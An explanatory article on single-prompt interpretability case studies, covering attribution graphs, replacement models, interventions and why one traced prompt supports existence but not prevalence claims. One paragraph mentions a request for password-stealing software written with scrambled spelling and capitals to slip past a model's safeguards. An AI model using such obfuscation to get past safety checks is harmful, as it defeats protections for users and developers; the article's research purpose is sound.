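# Existence and prevalence claims in single-prompt interpretability case studies

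## What is a single-prompt case study?

A single-prompt case study is a study of how a language model computed its answer to one chosen input, usually with a few variants of that input as checks. The input, or prompt, may be a question, an unfinished sentence or the first line of a poem. The researcher records the model's internal activity while it produces the next word and works out which internal steps led to that word. This can show that the model is able to compute something in a certain way, but not how often it does so, and readers easily confuse the two.

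Single-prompt case studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that looks inside a neural network for the mechanisms, or internal steps, by which it turns an input into an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that this research is needed because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers have often looked for the circuit behind a whole task, meaning the subset of a model's components that carries it out. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call their work somewhat unusual because it explains individual prompts instead. They developed their method at the AI company Anthropic, largely on a small research model with 18 layers. A companion paper published the same day, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues,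 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, and contains the best-known single-prompt case studies.

### Tokens, layers and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters, and outputs new tokens one at a time. For each new token, it computes a probability for every candidate. The model processes the input through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with large collections of simple units called neurons. At every position, the model carries a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it.

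Listing the active neurons and what each one stands for mostly fails to explain a model's answer, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this is partly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

Interpretability researchers therefore re-describe the activity in terms of features. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that responds to a recognisable concept or pattern, such as the word "capital" or text about Texas. Some features are easier to recognise by their effect, such as one that raises the probability of the token "Austin". To name a feature, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most and looks at the tokens it promotes. The names are rough. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt about the basketball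 player Michael Jordan, they grouped under his name a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

Features scored better than neurons on every measure Ameisen and colleagues used, though they add that the rest of their method is still informative when run on neurons. Later work has narrowed the gap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features of the kind described next are "neurons in disguise", and that graphs that start from neurons can also pick out relevant units. Its comparison used 30 prompts and matched the number of active units. One family of learned features accounted for more of the computation than the neurons did, and another did not.

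### The replacement model

To get from features to a trace, Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model: a more readable approximation of the original, in which features stand in for the neurons. The part they train for this purpose is a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates the MLP layers. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. In symbols, if $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

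$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where the matrices $W$ hold the learned connections and JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Training pushes $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ towards the true MLP output and at the same time penalises the use of many features at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. That sparsity is what makes the result readable.

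It is also an imperfect approximation. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%.

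The replacement model predicts a different next token from the original model half the time, so it is a poor guide to any particular answer. The researchers therefore correct it for the prompt they are studying. They run the original model on that prompt and measure, at every layer and token position, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They add this difference back in as an error node, which nobody can interpret. The transcoder does not imitate the attention layers, so the researchers copy the original model's attention patterns, which show where each position drew information from, and hold them fixed. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it may use different mechanisms to do so.

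### The attribution graph

With attention fixed and errors filled in, every direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear: the total input to a feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. An attribution graph draws these contributions. It is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

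$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the activation of $s$ on this prompt multiplied by the strength of the connection between the two.

Nearly everything in that formula depends on the prompt. The activation $a_s$ does, and so does the part of $w_{s \to t}$ that runs through attention, since the model attends differently to different text. The error nodes also change from prompt to prompt, and only features that were active on this one appear. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point but becomes less accurate further away. Some connections in a transcoder stay the same for all inputs, but the researchers found these hard to interpret outside narrow domains such as the addition of small numbers, because millions of features share one residual stream and many strong connections join features that are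 never active together.

Even for a short prompt, the raw graph can have millions of edges. A pruning algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output, through all paths, and deletes the weak ones. The default settings typically remove nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Researchers can choose how heavily to prune. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining graph accounts for.

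The remaining graph is still too large to take in, so the researchers group its nodes by hand into supernodes, sets of features that play the same part on this prompt. For example, three features that respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts become one supernode if all that matters is that the word starts with a D. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering algorithms and found none sufficient. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a later attempt to automate the step, but grouping by hand has remained common. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that takes images as well as text, human experts derive the final circuit from each prompt's graph. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the two original papers, reports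 that the work takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words.

### A worked example: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce their method with an unfinished sentence, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku assigns a probability of 98% to "Austin" as the next word. A person who did not know the answer by heart would need two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A language model could instead have memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training data, without representing Texas as an intermediate step. Because the output would be the same either way, the researchers examined the model's internal computation.

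On this prompt they found several groups of active features. Some respond to the word "capital" or to the idea of a capital city, one of them in several languages. Others respond to text about various aspects of Texas, such as its law and government, without being specific to Dallas or Austin. Another group, which the researchers labelled "say a capital", promotes the names of capitals in general, and a "say Austin" group promotes the token "Austin". One feature in the "say Austin" group is active on passages about landmarks in central Texas. They put it there because the token it promotes is what matters on this prompt.

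The edges between the groups make up the following account:

- The Dallas features, with some help from features for the word "state", activate the Texas features.
- Alongside this, the features for "capital" activate the "say a capital" features.
- The Texas and "say a capital" features together raise the probability of "Austin", partly by a direct connection to the output and partly through the "say Austin" features.
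- A further edge runs straight from Dallas to "say Austin" and bypasses Texas.

That last edge is the shortcut, and it looks like the memorised association the researchers had set out to distinguish from reasoning. They conclude that two-step reasoning and the shortcut are both present on this prompt.

The account so far describes the replacement model. To test whether it holds for Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, the researchers intervene on the original model. They suppress, add or swap features inside it and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts. After fixing the labels and groups, they choose a group and set its features to a new value, which for suppression is usually a negative multiple of the old one. They feed the altered contribution into the original model over a chosen range of layers, keeping the attention patterns unchanged, and record how strongly the other groups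 respond and what the model outputs. A match with the graph raises confidence in the mechanism, though more for some parts than for others. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect on the model's output as the most important evidence.

In the Dallas case, the researchers suppressed the groups of features one at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features and, with it, that of the "say Austin" features, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model then answered with capitals of other states. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the most likely completions were "Albany" at 34% and "Sacramento" at 33%. Suppressing the "capital" features instead weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the completions were no longer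 capitals.

The swap is a stronger test. If the answer passes through a representation of Texas, replacing it with a representation of another state should change the answer to that state's capital. The researchers also traced a prompt that was identical except that it named Oakland instead of Dallas, and found a matching graph with California features in place of the Texas ones. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt and the Dallas features were still active, so the shortcut alone was not enough to keep the answer at "Austin".

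They repeated the swap with features from four more prompts:

| Source of the new features | Features in place of Texas | Strength of the injection | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the state containing Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| the state containing Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| the province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
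| the country containing Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| the empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

Swapping in places that are not US states required a much stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanism the model uses on the Dallas prompt. All five swaps used that one prompt. Other studies have since tested the mechanism on prompts about many cities.

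### Two claims from one example

A reader might conclude from the Dallas example that Claude 3.5 Haiku can reason in two steps, or that it usually does. The first conclusion is an existence claim, meaning a claim that a model uses a given mechanism on at least one input. If the trace is right, the Dallas prompt is such an input, and the claim is true no matter how many other prompts the model answers from memory.

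The second reader has made part of a prevalence claim, which is a claim that a model uses a given mechanism on a stated share of a stated set of inputs. "Usually" loosely means a share of more than half, but the reader hasn't stated the set. It might be all questions about the capital of the state containing some US city, all questions that call for an unstated intermediate fact, or everything that people type into the model in a week. Each of these is a different prompt population, the set of inputs over which someone claims a frequency, and the share could be high in one and low in another. A complete prevalence claim, using invented numbers, would be that the model computes the state first on at least 80% of capital questions about the 300 largest US cities, which include Dallas. One could check that by tracing or testing a sample of those questions.

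Lindsey and colleagues use both kinds of wording in their paper's introduction. They present their case studies as "existence proofs", meaning "concrete evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts". A few paragraphs earlier, they write that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps "in its head".

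## What does one traced prompt prove?

A researcher who has traced the Dallas prompt could make any of five claims, listed in this table from narrowest to widest.

| Claim | Wording for the Dallas prompt | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| About the graph | The replacement model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin | An attribution graph of the prompt |
| About the prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku itself took that route on this prompt | Evidence from the original model, chiefly interventions |
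| Existence | Claude 3.5 Haiku can take that route | One prompt on which it does |
| Prevalence | Claude 3.5 Haiku takes that route on most questions of this type | A stated prompt population, a sample from it and a count |
| About models in general | Language models take that route | The same count in a range of models |

If the claim about the prompt is true, so is the existence claim, because a model that has done something once can do it. The prevalence claim needs evidence from other prompts, since further tests on the Dallas prompt only make it more certain what happened there. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own method. They call an attribution graph "locally valid" and describe globally valid connections as a goal their work does not reach.

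So one prompt can establish at most the existence claim, and only if what the researcher finds in the replacement model also holds in the original model. Most of the difficulty is in showing that it does.

### From the graph to the original model

The local replacement model matches the original's output on the traced prompt only because the researchers correct it, so the match is no evidence that the two models work alike. Ameisen and colleagues add that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training text might have learned a different function from the original's, and might then give wrong outputs on unfamiliar text. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for agreement in mechanism as well as output, and they measure it by perturbing both models in the same way and comparing the effects.

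A graph can look complete and still be unfaithful to the model. One traced prompt was an analogy that asks what is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed that path into features in layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other, and the shorter graph did not show this interaction. If the original model works that way, the more readable graph has the causal structure wrong.

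Their measurements suggest that short links in a graph are more reliable than long chains. Over 20 prompts, they switched off each feature and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned it. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every influence correctly. In a broader test, they disturbed both the local replacement model and the original and compared the changes one layer later. The changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the normalised error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. This matters because the best-known findings are about chains, such as the one from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

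Other failures are easier to notice because they leave the researcher without an explanation. An error node has no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for password-stealing software. The request used scrambled spelling and capitals to try to get past the model's safeguards. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not determine what triggered the refusal.

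Because attention is frozen, the graph also leaves out why the model moved information from one word to another, though it includes the information that moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, the graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", and contained nothing about how the model identified 1945 as correct. By searching separately, the researchers found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial.

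A readable but unfaithful graph can lead researchers to make a false existence claim, so they use interventions to guard against this. An uninformative graph does little harm because nobody bases an existence claim on it.

### Interventions that cannot fail

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to the output of many layers, which makes it hard to suppress inside the original model. Changing its contribution at every layer while the model runs would count the effect twice, because a change at layer 2 already alters what layer 3 computes. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They compute the altered MLP outputs once, in advance, and hold the MLP layers at those values up to a chosen intervention layer. After that layer, the model recomputes its MLP outputs.

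No MLP layer can react to the change inside the range that the researchers hold fixed. If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, and B lies within that range, suppressing A will lower B by the amount the edge implies, because the experiment repeats the sum from which the researchers computed the edge. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this sort of validation is trivial. If the graph continues from B to a third feature C and then to a word, the fall in B comes "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, and the real test is whether C and the word also respond.

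Beyond the intervention layer, the result can contradict the graph, because mechanisms missing from the graph may outweigh a predicted effect, or a predicted indirect effect may not exist in the original model. On the Dallas prompt, the drop in the Texas features after the researchers suppressed the Dallas features may therefore be weak evidence, depending on which layers were involved. The change of answer from "Austin" to other state capitals is much stronger evidence, which is why Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on the model's output.

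Researchers also have some freedom in how they run these tests. Ameisen and colleagues typically intervene on several features at once, try a range of intervention layers and use the one with the largest effect. They then check whether other features and the output move in the predicted direction. They call this validation "very coarse". The graph also makes much finer predictions about how much each feature will change any other, but these mostly go untested.

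### How hard the researchers have to push

Interventions often work only at strengths well above anything that occurs naturally. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found a group of features that stand for the operation "antonym" in all three languages. When they suppressed these features and put in "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model answered with a synonym of "small" in the right language each time. They had to set the synonym features to six times their activity on that English prompt to get this result. The intervention began to work at about four times, and this threshold was fairly consistent across the languages.

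Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of intervention strengths "somewhat ad-hoc". They suspect they need such high strengths because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, and a stronger push on that part makes up for the rest. But at six times the usual activity, the model may be in a state that no text would produce, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its normal workings. The antonym result partly answers this objection, since a random disturbance would hardly produce the correct synonym in three languages. It supports the claim that these features can carry the operation. It is weaker evidence that they carry it alone at their normal strength, and on Ameisen and colleagues' explanation they probably don't.

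It is also easy to read too much into a single striking result. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 could come from the model adding the remaining 9 to itself, but a second test didn't fit that explanation. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9 instead, the model answered 91, not the 92 it would get by adding 6 to itself. The researchers advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt".

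### Driving a pathway and finding it in use

Even a clean intervention result shows only that a pathway can affect the model's behaviour when researchers intervene on it. The model may not rely on that pathway otherwise. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers usually don't state this limitation. Concluding that the model was using the pathway requires assuming that the intervention did not activate a dormant parallel circuit, an assumption they call pathway exclusivity. As an example of insufficient evidence, they describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues overwrote a model's activity along the direction that seemed to represent a known feature. The model's behaviour changed as expected, but activating a different direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change.

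Lin and Liu also examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five of the ten treated a successful validation test as causal support without saying what else had to be true. These included the paper by Dunefsky and colleagues whose graph-building method Ameisen and colleagues extended. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so their count can't show how common the omission is. Lindsey and colleagues do disclose that some of their interventions prove nothing.

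Tests that seem to support one another can also come apart. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads, the units within an attention layer that move information between words, in three openly available models. In one case, the model Qwen2.5-7B was adding and subtracting clock times:

- Switching off five selected heads damaged the answers on these prompts about four times as much as on any other type of prompt.
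- The activity of the selected heads contained readable information about the task.
- Restoring the leading head's normal activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

Quirke's next experiment suggested that the leading head does not help to select the operation, though most researchers would take the evidence so far as good support for that role. He copied the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. In a control, he copied the activity from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, and the gain was 1.338. The head was carrying general information about the prompt, and the addition answer rose along with everything else.

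The Dallas swap does better on this kind of test. When Lindsey and colleagues moved the California features into the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento", the kind of outright change of answer that Quirke requires. They did not report matched controls like Quirke's, but a shift in general context would be unlikely to produce exactly the right capital. The remaining doubt is about what the model does on the unmodified prompt. The Texas features were active there without intervention, and suppressing the Dallas features that feed them changed the answer, so the evidence for a route through Texas doesn't rest on the swap alone.

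Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. This is evidence that the model planned, meaning it chose a later word in advance and wrote towards it. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers then injected the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This figure measures how often the injection steered the ending, so it doesn't show how often the model plans on its own.

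That 70% is the share of cases in which the model followed a plan that the researchers had inserted. The result shows that the route from a planned word to a finished line exists and works in many poems, but it does not show how often the model chooses a word in advance without intervention.

To show that a model uses a pathway without intervention, researchers need to find it active on the untouched prompt and show that the output depends on it at its normal level of activity. The most direct test would be to set the pathway's features to zero and see what changes. But Ameisen and colleagues report that they often have to set features to a negative multiple of their normal value before the model's predictions change much. This pushes the model in the opposite direction instead of only removing the features, so many suppression experiments also partly drive the model. A pathway that runs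 only when researchers inject activity into the model doesn't support an existence claim.

### "A mechanism" and "the mechanism"

Researchers often find several mechanisms at work on the same prompt, as they did with the Dallas shortcut. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, they found one path that favoured sports in general and another that led from Jordan to basketball. Suppressing either path had a large effect on the answer but much less effect on the other path. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the sum as roughly 92, another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two to get 95.

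A trace can support the claim that the model used a mechanism on this prompt, but a graph with error nodes and frozen attention can't establish that nothing else contributed. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The mechanisms they did find may still be important. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a pathway may matter even if the model could have reached the same answer without it, especially when several pathways work together.

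### What one case refutes, and what an empty trace leaves open

One example is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Language models learn by predicting one word at a time, so when Lindsey and colleagues traced the "rabbit" couplet, they expected to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose each word only when it had to write it. They concluded instead that the model had selected "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the line. If their account is right, this one prompt refutes the general claim that language models only ever choose the next word, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is a language model.

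In logic, one counterexample also refutes an "always", but establishing one with a trace is much harder in practice. To refute the claim that the model always plans its rhymes, a researcher would need a poem in which it did not plan, and a trace that shows no planning does not prove that. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the model may not always plan, or that their transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words.

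There are several other ways to miss a mechanism that is present. By default, an attribution graph contains only active features, but sometimes one feature matters because it keeps another silent. Ameisen and colleagues describe how features for familiar names suppress a set of "can't answer" features. To find the suppressed features, they had to compare prompts about a known person with prompts about an invented one. A mechanism can also involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A researcher who looked for the exact features from one of these prompts on the other eleven could wrongly conclude that the mechanism was missing. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they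 try, so an unclear result is usual.

A negative result is stronger evidence when the researchers can show that their method would have found the mechanism if it had been there. To check his method, Quirke applied a version of his transfer test to internal states already known to carry a task from one prompt to another, and it detected them. He also trained three small models and found a transferable state in one of them. These checks covered only some of the conditions under which his main test had failed, and he concludes that a transferable state might still exist in parts of the models he didn't test.

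### Two older defences of the single case

Psychologists had similar arguments in the early 1980s, when critics often complained that laboratory experiments lacked external validity, meaning their results would not hold outside the laboratory because the participants were unrepresentative or the setting was artificial. The psychologist Douglas Mook replied in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that many experiments do not aim to generalise in this way. Some test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory. Others show what can happen, even if it rarely does.

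This defence carries over well to existence claims. If Lindsey and colleagues say only that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, it doesn't matter that few people ask it for couplets about rabbits. Mook also argued that an artificial setting can sometimes strengthen a conclusion. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues asked the model to complete the acronym of an organisation they had made up, the National Digital Analytics Group. The model could have remembered a well-known organisation's acronym, but is much less likely to have remembered an invented one.

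Mook's argument supports claims that something can happen, but not claims that it happens routinely. It also assumes that the effect did occur in the laboratory. A psychologist can usually observe the behaviour in question, whereas a researcher tracing a prompt observes the output and infers the mechanism through a replacement model. The argument therefore addresses the objection that a prompt is untypical, but not the objection that the graph is unfaithful.

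The other defence comes from neuropsychologists who study people with brain damage to learn how the undamaged mind works. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, argued that studies of single patients were the only valid basis for such inferences, given certain assumptions. One assumption, universality, is that everyone has roughly the same cognitive architecture, so findings from one patient apply to people in general. Another is that brain damage removes abilities without creating new ones.

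This second assumption fits language models poorly. An intervention is a kind of artificial damage, and the case Lin and Liu recount suggests that it can make the model use a route it doesn't normally use. Ameisen and colleagues also mention the opposite possibility, that components inactive before an intervention may partly correct for it.

Universality needs more care, because a single prompt is not equivalent to a single patient. Caramazza studied patterns of impaired performance, and a researcher needs many tests to establish a pattern in one patient. If the patient corresponds to the model, a traced prompt corresponds to one answer on one test.

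A model uses the same learned weights for every prompt, so universality holds within one model in a very strong sense. But those weights contain both the route through Texas and the shortcut, and the input affects how much each contributes. The mechanism can differ even between close variants of a prompt. In the antonym study, 27 features made up the multilingual parts of the mechanism. Of these, 20 were active on the English, French and Chinese versions, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the pruned graphs for all three. The shared weights determine which mechanisms are available, but not how often the model uses each one.

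Researchers have to test whether universality holds between models, because language models differ in size, training data and design, whereas human beings belong to one species. Ameisen and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with their 18-layer research model on two-digit addition and found similar families of features in both. The smaller model's features were less precise, and it got 98.6% of the sums right, against 100% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is encouraging for the idea that models share mechanisms, but it covers two models from one company on a narrow and unusually regular task.

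## What does one example say about frequency?

If the trace of the Dallas prompt is right, the existence claim is true. Whether the example also supports a prevalence claim depends on how the researchers chose that prompt. A prompt drawn at random from a stated population gives a little information about frequency, while one kept because its graph turned out to be readable gives almost none.

### One prompt drawn at random

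In the most favourable case, a researcher names a prompt population, draws one prompt from it at random, traces it without error and finds the mechanism. If the model uses the mechanism on a share $p$ of the population, the chance of this result was $p$. A share below 5% would give this result less than one time in twenty, so the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 5%. This is an exact one-sided bound. The more common two-sided interval, also exact, splits the 5% risk between its two ends and runs from 2.5% to 100%. On the two-sided interval, one random success supports the claim that the model uses the mechanism on at least one prompt in forty, but not that it usually does.

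A Bayesian calculation looks more generous. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of $p$ seemed before the trace, and multiplies it by the chance of the observed result. If every value of $p$ seemed equally plausible, the result is a distribution that statisticians call Beta(2,1), with density $2p$:

$$\text{mean} = \int_0^1 p \cdot 2p \, dp = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{5th percentile} = \sqrt{0.05} \approx 22\%$$

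On this calculation, the odds are three to one that the model uses the mechanism on more than half of the population.

The frequency estimated from one trace depends heavily on the prior. A flat prior already has a mean of 50% and gives even odds that the mechanism occurs in a majority of prompts. One trace showing the mechanism raises that mean to 67%. A reader who expects most mechanisms to be rare might start instead from Beta(1,9), which has a mean of 10%. The same trace moves that reader to Beta(2,9), with a mean of about 18%. Both readers reason correctly, but one observation is too little to outweigh their different priors.

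### One prompt found by searching

Lindsey and colleagues did not choose the Dallas prompt at random. They describe the examples in their paper as success cases, where they managed to learn something interesting. Even if the traces were perfect, selecting for successes would affect what we can infer from one example about how often a mechanism occurs.

Suppose a model uses a mechanism on 5% of prompts, and a researcher traces 50 random prompts, looking for an example to publish. The chance of finding at least one is

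$$1 - (1-p)^n = 1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

The researcher will very probably find an example to show, even though the model does something else on 19 prompts out of 20. The table gives the chance of at least one success for other frequencies and shorter searches.

| True frequency of the mechanism | 1 prompt tried | 10 prompts tried | 50 prompts tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
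| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In a single random draw, a success is ten times as probable if the true frequency is 50% as if it is 5%, so the example helps to distinguish the two. In a search of 50 prompts, finding at least one success is only about 1.08 times as probable. The search also weakens the lower bound. A reader who knows that the researcher tried 50 prompts and found at least one example can rule out only frequencies below about 0.1%. A reader who does not know how many prompts the researcher tried can't put a figure on the lower bound and can conclude only that an example exists.

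A researcher who kept a record can easily report how many prompts they traced, how they chose them, and how many showed the mechanism. "We traced 50 random prompts and found the mechanism on three" gives an estimated frequency of 6%. If the same researcher wrote only "Here is a prompt on which we found the mechanism," readers could not estimate the frequency.

A long search can also weaken the existence claim, because it creates more opportunities for a convincing but false example to appear by chance. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, describe the equivalent risk in psychology. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher analysing pure noise needs about 20 attempts on average to get one significant result. Getting significant results by chance in two separate participants takes about 400 attempts, and in three about 8,000. A second prompt that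 shows the same mechanism therefore adds a good deal of protection against a chance finding. As a different precaution, Lindsey and colleagues tried to run their validation experiments only after they had picked out a case of interest, so that the outcome of an intervention wouldn't influence the initial choice. This makes the individual cases more believable but doesn't show how common they are.

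### The readable quarter

Lindsey and colleagues report that about a quarter of prompts yielded satisfying insight, but they warn that this figure is difficult to pin down precisely. They call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limits of their tools.

The quarter is the method's success rate, not the frequency of any particular mechanism. A graph counts towards it if the researchers felt they understood something, whatever they found. The researchers mostly don't know what the model did on the other three quarters of prompts, so it may have used the same mechanism there too.

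That ignorance limits any prevalence claim, and a simple calculation shows how much. Let $r$ be the share of prompts with readable graphs, and let $q$ be the share of those readable prompts on which the mechanism appears. The overall frequency $p$ then lies somewhere in the range

$$q\,r \;\le\; p \;\le\; q\,r + (1-r)$$

As an illustration, if a quarter of the prompts were readable ($r = 0.25$) and the mechanism appeared on half of those, the readable prompts would contribute 12.5 percentage points to the overall frequency. That frequency would be 12.5% if the model never used the mechanism on the unreadable prompts and 87.5% if it always did.

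The gap between the two bounds is always $1-r$, here 75 percentage points because a quarter of the graphs are readable. Tracing more prompts at the same success rate would not narrow it. Even a mechanism that appeared on every readable prompt could have an overall frequency of only 25%, so the readable graphs alone cannot establish that a model uses a mechanism on most prompts.

To get a better estimate, a researcher has to assume something about the unreadable prompts. If the model treats them like the readable ones, the overall frequency is 50% in this illustration. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because graphs with frozen attention tend to miss mechanisms that work by changing where the model attends. In their study of opposites, Lindsey and colleagues could not see one crucial step, in which the "antonym" features help to bring up the idea of "large", because it seems to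 work by redirecting attention. Readable graphs will therefore tend to under-represent such mechanisms and over-represent those that run through clearly labelled features.

I made up the figure of one half for this example, and the figure of one quarter comes from prompts that one team chose to try on one model, so the rate might be different for a random sample of user questions. The calculation also assumes that every readable graph is correct, which the researchers don't claim.

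### A share of what?

Even a researcher who could read every graph would need to choose a total to measure frequency against, and that choice can change the result considerably. Suppose a model can name the capital of the state containing any of the 300 largest US cities. It has memorised the answers for the 30 best-known cities and works out the state first for the other 270. Real models mix the two routes, as the Dallas graph shows, but separating them simplifies the arithmetic. The numbers in this table are invented, and each row adds one assumption to the rows above it.

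| What the researcher counts | Added assumption | Share using the two-step route |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, each put once into the same template | The model works out the state for 270 of 300 | 90% |
| Users' questions about these cities | 70% of the questions concern the 30 best-known cities | 30% |
| Sampled answers to those questions | In 40% of answers, the model writes out the state's name before the capital, so it has no hidden step to take | 18% |
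| All answers the model gives to users | One question in 10,000 is of this type | 0.0018% |
| All tokens the model writes for users | An average answer has 200 tokens, and the route settles one of them | About one in 11 million |

The model's internal mechanisms are the same in every row, but "the model usually reasons in two steps about state capitals" is true in the first row and false in the second. Without "about state capitals", the claim would be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Which row matters depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has a general procedure or a table of memorised answers needs the rate on the template, where famous and obscure cities count equally. Someone who wants to know what happens when people use the model needs the rate in real traffic.

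Published studies already use several of these units. An attribution graph explains the choice of a single token, so Lindsey and colleagues needed one graph for the word "rabbit" in their couplet and another for the word "like" earlier in the same line. They report that the planning features were active only at the line break, so someone counting tokens would find them on one token in a couplet of sixteen words, while someone counting poems would record the couplet as planned. Later studies took up the separate question of how often the model plans across many poems.

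Answers can also vary between samples from the same prompt. A language model normally picks each word at random according to its computed probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different second lines. Lindsey and colleagues sampled 500 endings per experiment to estimate how an intervention changed the last word of the poem. The model's activity at the line break was the same for all 500, since it depends only on the text up to that point and on the intervention, but the lines that followed could differ. Even for one prompt, then, how often the model has a rhyme ready can differ from how often it ends the line with that rhyme.

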